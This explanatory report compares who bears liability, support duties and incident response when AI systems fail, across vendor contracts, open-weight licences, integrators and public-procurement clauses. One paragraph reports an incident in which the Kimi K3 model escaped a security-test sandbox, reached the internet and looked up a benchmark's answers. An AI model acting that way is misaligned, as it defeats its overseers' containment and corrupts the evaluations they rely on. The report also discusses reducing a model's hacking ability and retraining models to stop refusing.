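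OpenAI's own figures can mislead in the other direction. The company warns that it averages them across all tiers, models and types of error, so an individual customer's experience may differ. Suppose one model handles 5 per cent of all requests and fails completely for six hours. Average availability for the month would still be 99.96 per cent, but customers who depend on that model would have had only 99.2 per cent. The clinic needs a record of its own requests, and its contract has to specify whose measurements count.

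Anthropic's record looks worse by its own figures. It reported about 99.05 per cent availability for the Claude API over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, according to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026). A 99.5 per cent target would have allowed just under 11 hours. The institute, which studies the reliability of data centres, considers the reported level substandard for business software.

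Status pages also give little detail about causes. One record, OpenAI's *Some users may experience issues loading or starting conversations* (2026), shows that the company began investigating a fault on the evening of 3 February, applied a fix 19 minutes later and declared a full recovery about two hours after that. It doesn't explain what broke, so a customer can't judge whether the fault is likely to happen again.

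### How typical these terms are

TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts, has compared AI vendors' contracts with those for software sold as an online service. Mack published TermScout's figures in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, through Stanford's CodeX centre.

| Share of contracts in which the vendor | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
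| Also caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits to complying with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claims more rights over customer data than the service needs | 92% | 63% |

A third of the AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual-property claims. Mack describes the AI contracts only as a sampling and doesn't say how many there were or when TermScout collected them. The gap of 25 percentage points on documentation warranties is probably real unless the sample was tiny, but the seven-point gap on caps on vendors' liability could easily be chance. Capping liability is normal for all software, and AI vendors stand out more for how little they promise.

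By these measures, OpenAI and Anthropic offer better terms than most vendors. Both cap the customer's liability as well as their own, at least outside the indemnities, and both cover intellectual-property claims. Under their standard terms, neither trains its models on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. OpenAI gives the documentation warranty that most AI vendors in the sample left out. A clinic that went to a smaller vendor might well get worse terms, from a company with less money to pay a claim.

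### What large buyers can negotiate

A big enough customer can change the standard terms. Under OpenAI's agreement, a signed order form takes precedence over everything else, but companies rarely publish their order forms. Arbitration is usually private too, so outsiders seldom learn how a dispute ended or whether a clause was enforced. The US government is the exception, because its negotiated terms are public.

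The government got favourable terms. In the April 2026 version, OpenAI dropped arbitration and the customer's duty to indemnify it. OpenAI can't materially reduce the service without the government's consent, and it must refund unused fees if it discontinues something the government has paid for. The liability cap no longer applies to death or personal injury caused by OpenAI's negligence, so a clinic that could prove negligence might hope to recover much more of the £150,000.

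The government won only a partial concession on the customer's indemnity, which OpenAI replaced with a warranty that the customer's applications will not lead to third-party claims against OpenAI. The customer is still making a promise about harm it may be unable to prevent, although a claim for breaking that promise would normally fall under the cap.

Anthropic's government terms of 2025 are less generous on injuries. They lift its cap only for death or injury from gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which are much harder to prove than ordinary negligence. The two companies' exceptions otherwise have almost the same wording, so the government may have proposed the text and Anthropic may have bargained it down. Anthropic did add a warranty that it developed its services, and intends them to operate, in accordance with their model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and test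 results. It also promised not to weaken overall security materially. The model-card warranty comes closer to a promise about the model's behaviour than anything in Anthropic's standard terms, but it does not guarantee that the model will operate as intended.

These changes don't show what a large private company could get. According to OpenAI's addendum, some standard terms conflict with procurement law, so the government did not win those changes by bargaining alone, and a bank or hospital group has no such law to rely on.

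For private buyers, most of the public information comes from consultants who sell help with negotiating. One such firm, Redress Compliance, says in *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts* that it has reviewed more than 100 AI agreements. It advises businesses that depend on these services to secure an uptime SLA with credits. It puts the observed availability of both the Claude and ChatGPT APIs at roughly 99.5 per cent, which supports its argument but is close to Anthropic's own figure. Its guide to Anthropic contracts recommends negotiating seven clauses, which cover falling prices, the retirement of old models, data retention, intellectual-property indemnities, committed spending, SLAs with financial penalties, and renewal and termination. None of the seven headings mentions wrong answers or the people they might injure.

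## What support and recourse come with self-hosted open weights

A clinic that downloads an open-weight model has no vendor to negotiate with. It usually pays nothing, and its only agreement with the developer is the licence that comes with the files, which lets it copy, run and change the model. If the clinic wants help when the model fails, it has to buy that separately, and companies sell much more support for the software around the model than for the model's answers.

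### The terms of the licences

Many developers release their models under licences written years ago for ordinary software. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, while xAI, Alibaba and Mistral have released models under Apache 2.0, according to Legaltech News' *Open Source AI Versus Proprietary AI Models*. Both licences supply the work "as is", so the clinic takes the model with whatever faults it has. They also exclude two promises that the law adds to many sales, that a product is of ordinary quality and that it suits the buyer's purpose. The clinic therefore has no contract claim if the model is bad at reading patients' messages.

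The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using the work. It says the developer is not liable for damages of any kind, including losses from stopped work or computer failure, even if the developer was negligent or had been warned that such losses were possible. The developer is still liable where the law requires it, for example after deliberate or grossly negligent acts, or where it has accepted liability in writing.

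Some developers write their own licence, as the Beijing company Moonshot AI did for Kimi K3, a very large model it released in 2026. Its "as is" clause covers the software "and any output and results therefrom". Under older licences, someone could argue that a model's answers aren't part of the software, but Moonshot's clause covers them explicitly. The licence also excludes liability for any claim, in contract, tort or otherwise.

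So the clinic can expect nothing from the developer after the forty cancellations, whereas with a closed model it could have claimed up to the liability cap, which would be £24,000 after a year. The clinic is better off on indemnities, though. OpenAI's ordinary terms require customers to indemnify it against outsiders' claims about their applications, but neither Apache 2.0 nor the Kimi K3 licence requires this of an organisation that only uses the model. The licence's disclaimers, like a cap in a contract, don't bind the injured patient. If the patient sued Moonshot and won £150,000, the licence would give Moonshot no right to recover the money from the clinic, although Moonshot might still seek a contribution under general law.

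Moonshot's licence has become stricter. Willison (2026) notes that the earlier Kimi K2 used the MIT licence with one added paragraph requiring very large businesses to display the model's name. The K3 licence keeps that rule and adds another for companies that sell access to the model. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, they need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Purely internal use is exempt from both rules. The clinic's assistant is not internal, because patients see its output, but neither rule applies to it. The clinic is far too small for the display rule, and the rule on selling access covers only services that give users a kind of control over the model that a booking assistant doesn't.

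### Selling a promise the developer didn't make

Section 9 of Apache 2.0 lets anyone who redistributes the work charge a fee to provide support, a warranty or an indemnity, or to accept other liability. The distributor may do so only on its own behalf, and must indemnify the developer and other contributors against claims arising from these commitments.

Suppose a distributor installs an Apache-licensed model for the clinic and, for £300 a month, promises to pay up to £20,000 if the model misreads messages and appointments are lost. Only the distributor would owe that money. If the clinic tried to hold the model's developer to the promise, the licence would require the distributor to defend the developer and pay any resulting judgment. A patient's negligence claim about the model itself would probably fall outside this indemnity, because it wouldn't arise from the distributor's promise. A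 firm could make the same offer for a model under the MIT licence, which has no clause about such promises.

A distributor takes less risk by promising to keep the software running than by promising correct answers. If it sold a warranty on correct answers to 50 clinics, it would take in £180,000 a year. But all 50 would run the same weights, so a fault in them could affect every clinic in the same week, and 50 full claims would cost £1 million. The licence allows the distributor to retrain the model, but it would need people who know how, and it might not have the developer's training data.

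### Support for the software

Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, sells support for open-source software, including some self-hosted AI models. Its RHEL AI product packages what an organisation needs to run a model, including vLLM, a program that loads the weights and handles requests. The support policy for RHEL AI covers vLLM and the drivers for the graphics processors, provided that customers use them through RHEL AI's own interfaces. It also covers the versions of IBM's Granite models listed in Red Hat's documentation, but no other models. The policy doesn't specify what support for a model includes, so a clinic that expects somebody to retrain Granite after a run of wrong answers should get that commitment in writing.

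Red Hat also tests models from other developers, measuring their speed and cost on different hardware and their accuracy on benchmark tasks. It calls those that complete this process "validated", but tells customers that they are "not supported, indemnified, certified or guaranteed in any way". It refers licensing questions to the model's developer, whose licence will usually disclaim all responsibility for the model.

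Red Hat's technical documentation gives a different impression. *Validated model support levels* states that the company "ships the model and provides support" both for validated models and for "enabled" ones, which have had less testing. Perhaps Red Hat will help a customer get such a model running but won't take responsibility for its output. A buyer can't be sure from the two pages, and would do well to ask which page the contract follows.

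How fast help arrives depends on the subscription. Red Hat's *Production Support Terms of Service* gives these times for a first response:

| Severity of the problem | Standard | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most severe) | 1 business hour | 1 hour |
| 2 | 4 business hours | 2 hours |
| 3 | 1 business day | 4 business hours |
| 4 | 2 business days | 8 business hours |

If the clinic's server crashes at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, a Red Hat Standard customer waits until Monday for a response. A Premium customer should hear back by 3 a.m., but Red Hat asks for a named contact who stays available until the problem is solved, so the clinic also needs an employee available overnight. NVIDIA, the chip maker, also sells round-the-clock support for its AI software, with a one-hour response in the most severe cases, though its support policy describes response times as targets that may vary.

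These are response times, and a repair may take much longer. A quick response also wouldn't help much with the forty cancellations, since the software was working normally and a support engineer could only confirm that within the hour.

### An indemnity for a particular model

IBM applies the indemnity in its client agreements to IBM-developed models that customers use in watsonx.ai, its platform for building AI applications. When it introduced this protection in 2023, IBM described it as an intellectual-property indemnity like the one it gives for its hardware and other software. Like the indemnities from OpenAI and Anthropic, it doesn't cover a patient's injury.

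IBM's *Granite* page offers the models as free downloads under Apache 2.0 and promotes the latest, Granite 4.2, for use on customers' own premises. A clinic that downloads Granite this way appears to get only the Apache terms, while one that gets an IBM model through watsonx.ai also gets the indemnity in its contract.

Copyright risk may be the most expensive part of going without a vendor for a business that publishes a model's output. Legaltech News says users of open-weight models usually can't see the training data, so they can't judge how likely the output is to infringe copyright. It adds that developers who disclaim all liability may have less motive to avoid infringement. It suggests open models for companies with technical staff and sensitive data that want a customised model for internal work. Companies with little expertise that plan to publish the output may be better off with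 a closed model.

### Open weights on a cloud company's machines

The clinic can also pay a cloud company to run an open-weight model for it. The clinic then doesn't have to keep a server running, but it loses some freedom in how it uses the model. Databricks, which hosts Kimi models for its customers, calls the hosted models "proprietary" and forbids customers from using them or their output to build a competing model or AI system. The Kimi K3 licence has no such restriction for someone who downloads the weights.

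A big host may be able to get promises from the developer that a clinic can't. A company of Databricks' size would need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3, and could ask for a warranty or early notice of faults as part of it. The clinic benefits from such promises only if the host passes them on in its own terms with the clinic.

| What the clinic has | Promise about the software | Promise about the model's answers | Indemnity |
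|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights alone | None | None | None |
| Red Hat support with a third-party model | Help within published response times | None | None for the model |
| An IBM model through watsonx.ai | Depends on the service agreement | The indemnity doesn't cover wrong answers as such | Intellectual-property claims |
| Kimi hosted by Databricks | Depends on the main cloud agreement | Depends on the main cloud agreement | Depends on the main cloud agreement |

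### What the operator gains

The clinic decides when its model changes because it runs its own copy. If a new version reads messages less well, the clinic can go back to the old file. A vendor cannot retire the model or suspend the clinic's access.

The clinic also keeps the logs and can shut the system off, and patients' messages never leave its machines. After the cancellations, it could rerun the forty messages on the same weights, changing the instructions or the wording to see when the misreading occurs. Because a model's answers to the same message often vary, the clinic would have to run each one many times. A customer of a closed model can try this too, but only while the vendor keeps that version available.

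If the instructions aren't the problem, both Apache 2.0 and the Kimi K3 licence allow the clinic to retrain the model on examples of messages like "I can't do Monday before ten".

### What the operator takes on

Whether self-hosting is practical depends on the model's size. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 data-centre processors with 141 gigabytes each. The clinic would more likely choose something like Granite 4, which IBM offers in sizes from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the smallest would need about 3 gigabytes, so an ordinary office computer could hold it, though a model that small may misread more messages.

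Staff cost more than the server. In a hypothetical budget, the clinic spends £38,000 a year on self-hosting: £8,000 on a server, £5,000 on software support and £25,000 on a third of an engineer's time. The closed model cost it £24,000. If ten clinics shared the arrangement and the total doubled, each would pay £7,600. Self-hosting therefore suits a hospital group much better than a single clinic, but in either case a part-time engineer can't monitor the system at night.

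Since no vendor will report wrong answers, the engineer has to watch for them, and also has to install security fixes. Those fixes can conflict with the wish to keep one version unchanged. Red Hat aims to keep each validated model working with at least the next two versions of vLLM. A clinic that keeps its model for years while updating vLLM may end up with a combination Red Hat never tested. If it stops updating vLLM, known security holes stay open.

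Operators also need to check the files they download. The Kimi K3 download page includes sample commands with a setting that lets code supplied with the model run on the operator's computer. An operator that uses this setting should read the code first and make sure a later download doesn't silently bring in a different version. IBM cryptographically signs its Granite models so operators can check that nobody has tampered with the files.

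Investigators will need to know exactly what was running. Operators often use compressed copies of a model, which need less memory, and Red Hat distributes such copies. Compression slightly changes the weights, which may change an occasional answer. If the clinic used a compressed copy, it would also have to test the original to find out whether the developer's model caused the misreading. The clinic should record the messages, the instructions, the settings, the version of vLLM and which copy of the weights it used.

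The set-up around the model can fail too. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, describes how a configuration mistake let Kimi K3 out of an isolated environment during security tests. The model reached the internet and looked up a benchmark's answers. The tester could fix the configuration, but Moonshot had no control over it. There was no direct harm, so the case doesn't show who would have paid for any. Similar failures inside a company may never become public, because the company holds the only logs and these licences don't require it to tell the developer.

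### Why a developer can't recall its weights

The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has a copy, so it can't recall a faulty model as a carmaker would recall a car. It can take the files off its own page, but other people may already have posted them elsewhere, which the licences allow. Apache 2.0 makes the copyright permission "perpetual" and "irrevocable", so a developer that regrets a release can't withdraw that permission. The Kimi K3 licence has no clause for withdrawing permission either.

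A careful clinic would probably install a corrected version if it heard about the fault, but someone using the model to break into computers would have good reason to keep the old one. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, warns that open models' growing hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

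A downloaded model doesn't come with the defences that a closed model's developer runs on its own computers, such as blocking suspicious requests. An open-weight developer has to build its protections into the weights, and operators can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is harder to undo, because somebody has to teach the model that knowledge.

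### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own apps and API on 23 October 2026 and released the weights in early November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model for particular kinds of work. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as this training grew, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the ability to security material in a general training dataset and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

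Moonshot then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose, with the software's usual defences switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives other models' scores on the same test.

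| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |

On 200 such tasks, the version with the security material would solve 181 and the released version 162. With that material, the extra training would have raised the score by about 57 points over Kimi K3, and removing the material reduced that gain by fewer than ten points. General coding skill seems to be enough for most of these tasks, so a developer that wanted a model much worse at hacking might have to accept one that is also worse at programming.

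The comparison is still useful, because developers rarely publish results for the same model trained with and without such material. It shows that Moonshot changed what its weights can do, even though its K3 licence disclaims all liability. Moonshot said it did so because it didn't want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports the decision amid wider fears that increasingly autonomous AI could make hacking much worse. Moonshot was also under pressure from Washington, which had accused it of using banned chips, so it may have acted partly to look responsible.

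Moonshot defends the release by arguing that closed models at least as capable had been public for three months or more, and that defenders need open models too, for instance to check old code that nobody has reviewed. The second argument is better. An open model can be less safe than a closed model that is at least as capable, because Moonshot can't cut off somebody who uses a downloaded copy to attack a hospital.

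Anyone with the weights, enough computing power and suitable data could also try to train the missing skills back in. A criminal who wanted a free model slightly better at hacking could download DeepSeek's.

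## What integrators promise and what happened when their work failed

A clinic that thinks the vendors' terms offer too little protection and self-hosting is too much work can pay an integrator to build and run its assistant. If the assistant fails, the clinic has one company to call. But the integrator usually buys the model on about the same terms the clinic would have got, so it may promise the clinic far more than it can recover from the vendor.

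### A $5 million claim

Suppose a hospital group pays an integrator $2.5 million a year for an assistant that books operations and tells patients how to prepare for them. The integrator promises that the assistant will give the hospitals' own fasting instructions, and accepts liability up to $5 million. The assistant runs on a closed model, for which the integrator has paid the vendor $200,000 over the past year. One weekend the assistant tells patients they may eat breakfast before surgery. Cancelled operations, extra staff and compensation cost the group $6 million.

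The integrator has broken a specific promise and owes the full $5 million. It then tries to recover the money from the vendor, whose terms cap liability at the last twelve months' fees, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms do.

| Party | Loss it bears | Share of the $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | $1 million | 17% |
| Integrator | $4.8 million | 80% |
| Model vendor | At most $0.2 million | 3% |

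The integrator may not recover even the $200,000. It promised correct fasting instructions, but the vendor promised at most that its service would match its documentation, so the vendor can argue that it kept its promise. The vendor can also argue that a payment to the hospitals is an indirect loss, which its terms exclude. If either argument succeeds, the integrator bears the whole $5 million.

The hospitals' protection therefore depends on the integrator's finances. If the integrator has $3 million in assets and insurance and recovers the $200,000, it can pay $3.2 million, and the hospitals bear $2.8 million instead of $1 million. A cautious integrator might avoid this risk by offering *back-to-back* terms, under which it promises its customer no more than its own supplier promised it. The hospitals would then recover $200,000 and bear the other $5.8 million, although they would still have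 only one company to contact.

An integrator that accepts the larger liability has a strong reason to prevent the failure. It could use ordinary software to insert the hospitals' fixed fasting text whenever a patient asks about food. This would work however the model behaves, because the model would never write the advice. The vendor has at most $200,000 at stake, so it has much less reason to retrain the model.

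### What the vendor won't reimburse

The vendor's uncapped indemnity for copyright claims may not cover an integrator, because an integrator's product combines the model with other software and both vendors have exclusions for combinations.

The two exclusions differ in their wording. Anthropic withdraws its indemnity "to the extent" that a claim arises from combining its services or output with someone else's technology or content. Suppose the hospitals' assistant copies a paragraph from a publisher's leaflet and sends it to patients through a texting service. The paragraph would infringe the publisher's copyright even without the texting service, so the integrator has a good argument that it keeps the indemnity.

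OpenAI says its indemnity for output does not apply where the customer combined the output with products that OpenAI didn't provide. Read literally, that exclusion could cover almost anything an integrator builds. An arbitrator might reject that reading because it would leave API customers with little of the indemnity that OpenAI advertises to them. But an integrator can't rely on an arbitrator doing so when it sets its price.

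The indemnity also covers only the vendor's customer, here the integrator. If the publisher sues the hospitals, they need a separate indemnity from the integrator, which then has to persuade the vendor to cover it. Both vendors want control of the defence, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gives it sole control, including the choice of lawyers. An integrator that has promised the hospitals a say in their own defence may be unable to keep both that promise and its agreement with the vendor. Delay is also a risk, because Anthropic is excused if late notice seriously harms the defence, and the news has to pass through two companies before it reaches Anthropic.

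An integrator can also owe money to its supplier. OpenAI requires its customers to indemnify it against outsiders' claims about the applications they build. An integrator almost certainly has to build one, because the same agreement forbids it to resell or lease access to its account but allows it to offer applications to end users. Suppose another patient sues OpenAI directly over the fasting advice and wins $2 million. OpenAI can ask the integrator for all of it, because the indemnity has no cap. The integrator would then owe $5 million to its customer and $2 million to OpenAI, a total of $7 million, and could still recover at most $200,000.

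The hospitals' rights and liabilities depend on whose account the assistant uses. Some customers hold the account with the model vendor themselves and have an integrator build on it. If the hospitals did this, they would have a direct claim against the vendor, but they might also have to indemnify the vendor for an application they didn't write. They would need the integrator to promise to cover that cost and to have enough money to do so.

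Hiring the model's developer to build the system shortens the chain of responsibility, since one company can then both rewrite the instructions and retrain the model. But developers use subcontractors too. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* sets rules for subcontractors on OpenAI's customer projects. They need a customer's written approval to move its data out of systems the customer manages, and they must keep proof of that approval for OpenAI. They must also record how they deal with each risk and fix problems within a time that depends on their severity. A subcontractor could follow all these security rules and still build an assistant that gives dangerous advice.

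### The US government's clause

A large customer can try to close these gaps by imposing the same duties on everyone in the chain. The US General Services Administration (GSA) spent much of 2026 working out how to do this. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have gone into GSA's own solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026), the draft would have required an incident report within 72 hours, daily updates after that and preservation of the evidence for 90 days.

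A second draft followed in June. It set separate duties for the model's developer, the system's operator, the integrator and the service provider (Holland & Knight, 2026). The main contractor, or *prime contractor*, had to write the right set of duties into each supplier's contract, a practice known as *flowdown*. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the draft also required notice within 72 hours of discovering an incident and disclosure of every language model in use and who filled each role.

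GSA dropped the four roles from the final version. Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely assigns them that way. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026) describe the other changes.

| | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
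| Notice of trouble | Within 72 hours of discovering an incident | Within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause |
| Which suppliers have duties | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers, each with their own list | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| How the prime contractor vets them | Due diligence | Best efforts |
| When the government may suspend a model | Until the contractor fixes its performance | At any time |

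The first row may matter most after a failure. An assistant could give a veteran the wrong fasting advice without anyone violating the clause, which deals mostly with protecting data. The contractor only has to make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. If the contractor made those efforts and the answer was still wrong, the 72-hour rule might not apply.

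The contractor also has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards, increases bias or makes its answers worse or less truthful. An integrator may be unable to do this, because the vendors' standard terms promise little or no notice of changes to a model. The flowdown should help, because a vendor that processes the government's requests on its own computers handles government data and so takes on duties of its own.

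Other arrangements may fall outside the clause. If an integrator runs downloaded open weights on its own machines, the model's developer never handles the data. The same may be true of Anthropic when an agency uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where Anthropic can't see the customer's content. In both cases the only company able to retrain the original model might have no duties under the clause. If the integrator has its own contract with the developer, it could still ask for that contract to include notice of faults.

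The government can run its own automated assessments of a model's bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". It can also ask how the contractor tested the model. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what ideological content means here. She worries that officials could use the phrase to exclude a vendor whose answers they dislike. Without a definition, contractors can't test for such content in advance.

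The clause may not cover logs. Wiley notes that the clause's definition of data outputs excludes technical information that the system generates. If that covers records of tool calls and errors, an agency that wants them after an incident should ask for them separately. The contractor must still supply guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on the model's configuration.

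The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept by clicking. This helps agencies, which might otherwise find a vendor's standard terms attached to a contract they had negotiated with somebody else. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failings, the clause also caps what the contractor owes towards shutting the system down at 25 per cent of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. The clause gives agencies ways to find a faulty model and stop using it, but those powers don't compensate a patient or require anybody to retrain the model.

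The prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, even when it didn't build anything. Integrators seldom publish their signed contracts, but the contract papers of Carahsoft, which resells AI services to federal agencies, are partly public. A 2024 copy includes OpenAI's terms, which give the agency a right to use the service and bind the agency to the OpenAI policies in effect when the contract starts. A reseller like this has little control over the model or the agency's use of it, but the new clause would make the reseller the party that the government calls first.

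The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, as *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) had reported it would. It is a "class deviation", which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. Officials can choose whether to add it to existing contracts. GSA also planned to include it in a November update of its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.

It builds on broader guidance from the White House budget office. In memo M-25-22, from April 2025, the office told agencies to write contracts that let them keep monitoring an AI system after buying it and that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. The memo is addressed to agencies, so these requirements bind a contractor only if an agency puts them in the contract.

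### European and Australian clauses

European public buyers also have model clauses, which are voluntary. A network of buyers supported by the European Commission revised them in March 2025 to match the AI Act. There is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for all others. Under the high-risk version, the system must record events automatically, and the buyer can have it audited. A supplier with reason to think the system doesn't meet the clauses must correct it immediately and tell the buyer.

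That duty to correct goes further than the GSA clause, which relies mainly on the government's power to stop using a model. The European clauses have become more useful since the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later. A city buying software to screen job applicants can use them to require logging and human oversight before the law does. But the clauses leave liability, payment and intellectual property to the rest of the contract. An integrator that promised to correct faults could still cap its liability for harm those faults had already caused. It would also need a similar promise from the model's developer before it could offer to have the model retrained.

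Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has written clauses for government purchases of AI systems, and others for services such as consulting where the seller may use AI to do the work. Under the services clauses, the seller needs the buyer's approval before using AI and stays responsible for what it delivers. The GSA clause mostly doesn't cover such services. It doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

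### Deloitte's refund

One of the best-known failures of AI in contract work was a report Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies health and welfare law, noticed that it credited a colleague of his with a book she had never written. The report also cited other works that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

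Deloitte supplied a corrected version that October, in which it disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Deloitte also gave up the last instalment of its fee, about A$98,000, or 22 per cent of the contract. The department said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed. But in places the new version replaced one false reference with several real ones, which made Rudge doubt that the original claims had rested on any particular evidence.

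Having a single contractor worked fairly well for the department, which got a corrected report and a partial refund within about three months of publication. It didn't have to go to court or work out why GPT-4o had invented a book. But an outsider found the errors before Deloitte or the department did. The refund was also for poor work, and would have been small compared with the harm if the government had changed people's benefits based on a false citation.

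Deloitte probably had nobody to pass the cost to. The department held the licence for the AI tool, which ran in the department's cloud account, so Deloitte may have had no vendor contract for it. A copyright indemnity like OpenAI's wouldn't have helped anyway, because citing a non-existent book doesn't infringe copyright. Deloitte could have avoided the loss by checking the references, which costs much less than retraining a model.

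The refund settled one contract and did not require other consultants to disclose their use of AI. A department that wants disclosure has to write it into the next contract, and the Australian model clauses include wording for that. The GSA clause might not cover a report like Deloitte's at all, since the report could count as the product of a contractor's internal tool, but the clause could still apply because the tool ran in the customer's cloud account.

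### Michigan's unemployment system

An older failure in Michigan hurt people who had no contract with anyone involved. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a system that processed benefit claims and looked for fraud. FAST Enterprises supplied the main software, SAS Institute worked on fraud detection, and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project. MiDAS was rule-based and contained nothing like a modern language model.

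The system compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the figures didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't reply, the system could treat that as grounds for finding fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

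An early state review of 22,427 decisions that the computer had made alone found that 93 per cent were wrong. A fuller review covered the period up to August 2015.

| How the agency decided | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The error rate was much lower when humans were involved, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. More than four in ten findings were still wrong, so human involvement was far from a reliable safeguard. An integrator that promises "human review" should therefore have to specify what the reviewer checks and how much time the reviewer has for each case.

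The agency stopped letting the computer decide alone in 2015, and by 2017 the state had refunded about $21 million. The refunds didn't compensate people for the bankruptcies and lost homes that some blamed on the accusations. In July 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. That October, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

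The state paid the $20 million. Claimants also sued the contractors and several officials in federal court. The case survived early attempts to dismiss it, but in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023) a federal appeals court upheld the judgment for the remaining defendants.

Michigan had chosen to send out accusations without having a person check them, and it could end that practice without the contractors' permission. That is a good reason to hold the state answerable, but a weaker reason to excuse firms that knew how the system would be used, since they were better placed than any claimant to see how often its rules produced false matches. The contracts could have required the firms to test the error rate before launch and repay the state for wrongful findings, but a claimant would still have needed a separate legal right to sue the firms. In late 2022, Michigan chose Deloitte as the new contractor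 to replace MiDAS.

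## Who can stop, explain and repair a failure

Michigan paid $20 million over MiDAS and could also stop the computer from deciding fraud cases alone. With newer AI systems, the party that pays often can't do much about the failure. Incident response starts with detecting and stopping the failure and preserving the evidence, followed by restoring the service, notifying people and correcting the fault. For the clinic's appointment assistant, different parties are responsible for these steps.

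| Step | Closed API model | Self-hosted open weights | System from an integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Clinic, from complaints; developer, if many customers have the same fault | Clinic | Integrator, from its logs; clinic, from complaints |
| Stop | Clinic or developer | Clinic | Integrator; clinic, by withdrawing calendar access |
| Preserve evidence | Clinic and developer, each its own records | Clinic | Integrator; developer too if the model is closed |
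| Restore | Clinic for the bookings, developer for the model service | Clinic | Whoever keeps the calendar backups; developer for a closed model service |
| Notify | Clinic tells patients; developer tells customers about model faults | Clinic tells patients | Integrator tells the clinic, which tells patients |
| Correct the model | Developer | Clinic, if it can retrain | Developer, or an integrator that holds open weights |

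A patient would probably look to the clinic for compensation in all three columns. But the clinic can stop, explain and repair a failure itself only if it runs the model and employs someone with the necessary skills.

### Noticing a fault and keeping the evidence

The clinic learns which appointments were wrong because patients call. The developer handles far more requests but usually can't tell which answers were wrong. In the earlier example, the assistant handles 10,000 requests a month and gets 300 wrong. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 17. If a new fault added eight wrong answers a month, the clinic couldn't distinguish the increase from chance.

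If an integrator ran the same assistant for 50 clinics, the fault would add about 400 errors, against chance variation of about 120, and the integrator would have a fair chance of noticing. Across 1,000 clinics, it would add 8,000 errors against variation of about 540, which would be unmistakable. But somebody has to collect the complaints from all those clinics in one place, and if the model has open weights, there may be nobody to send them to.

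An off switch works well when harm builds up slowly. A receptionist who stopped the assistant after the fifth complaint would have saved many of the forty appointments. But an off switch is little use against an agent that does all its damage in a few seconds. In that case, safeguards have to be in place beforehand, such as limiting the agent's permissions or adding a delay before its actions take effect.

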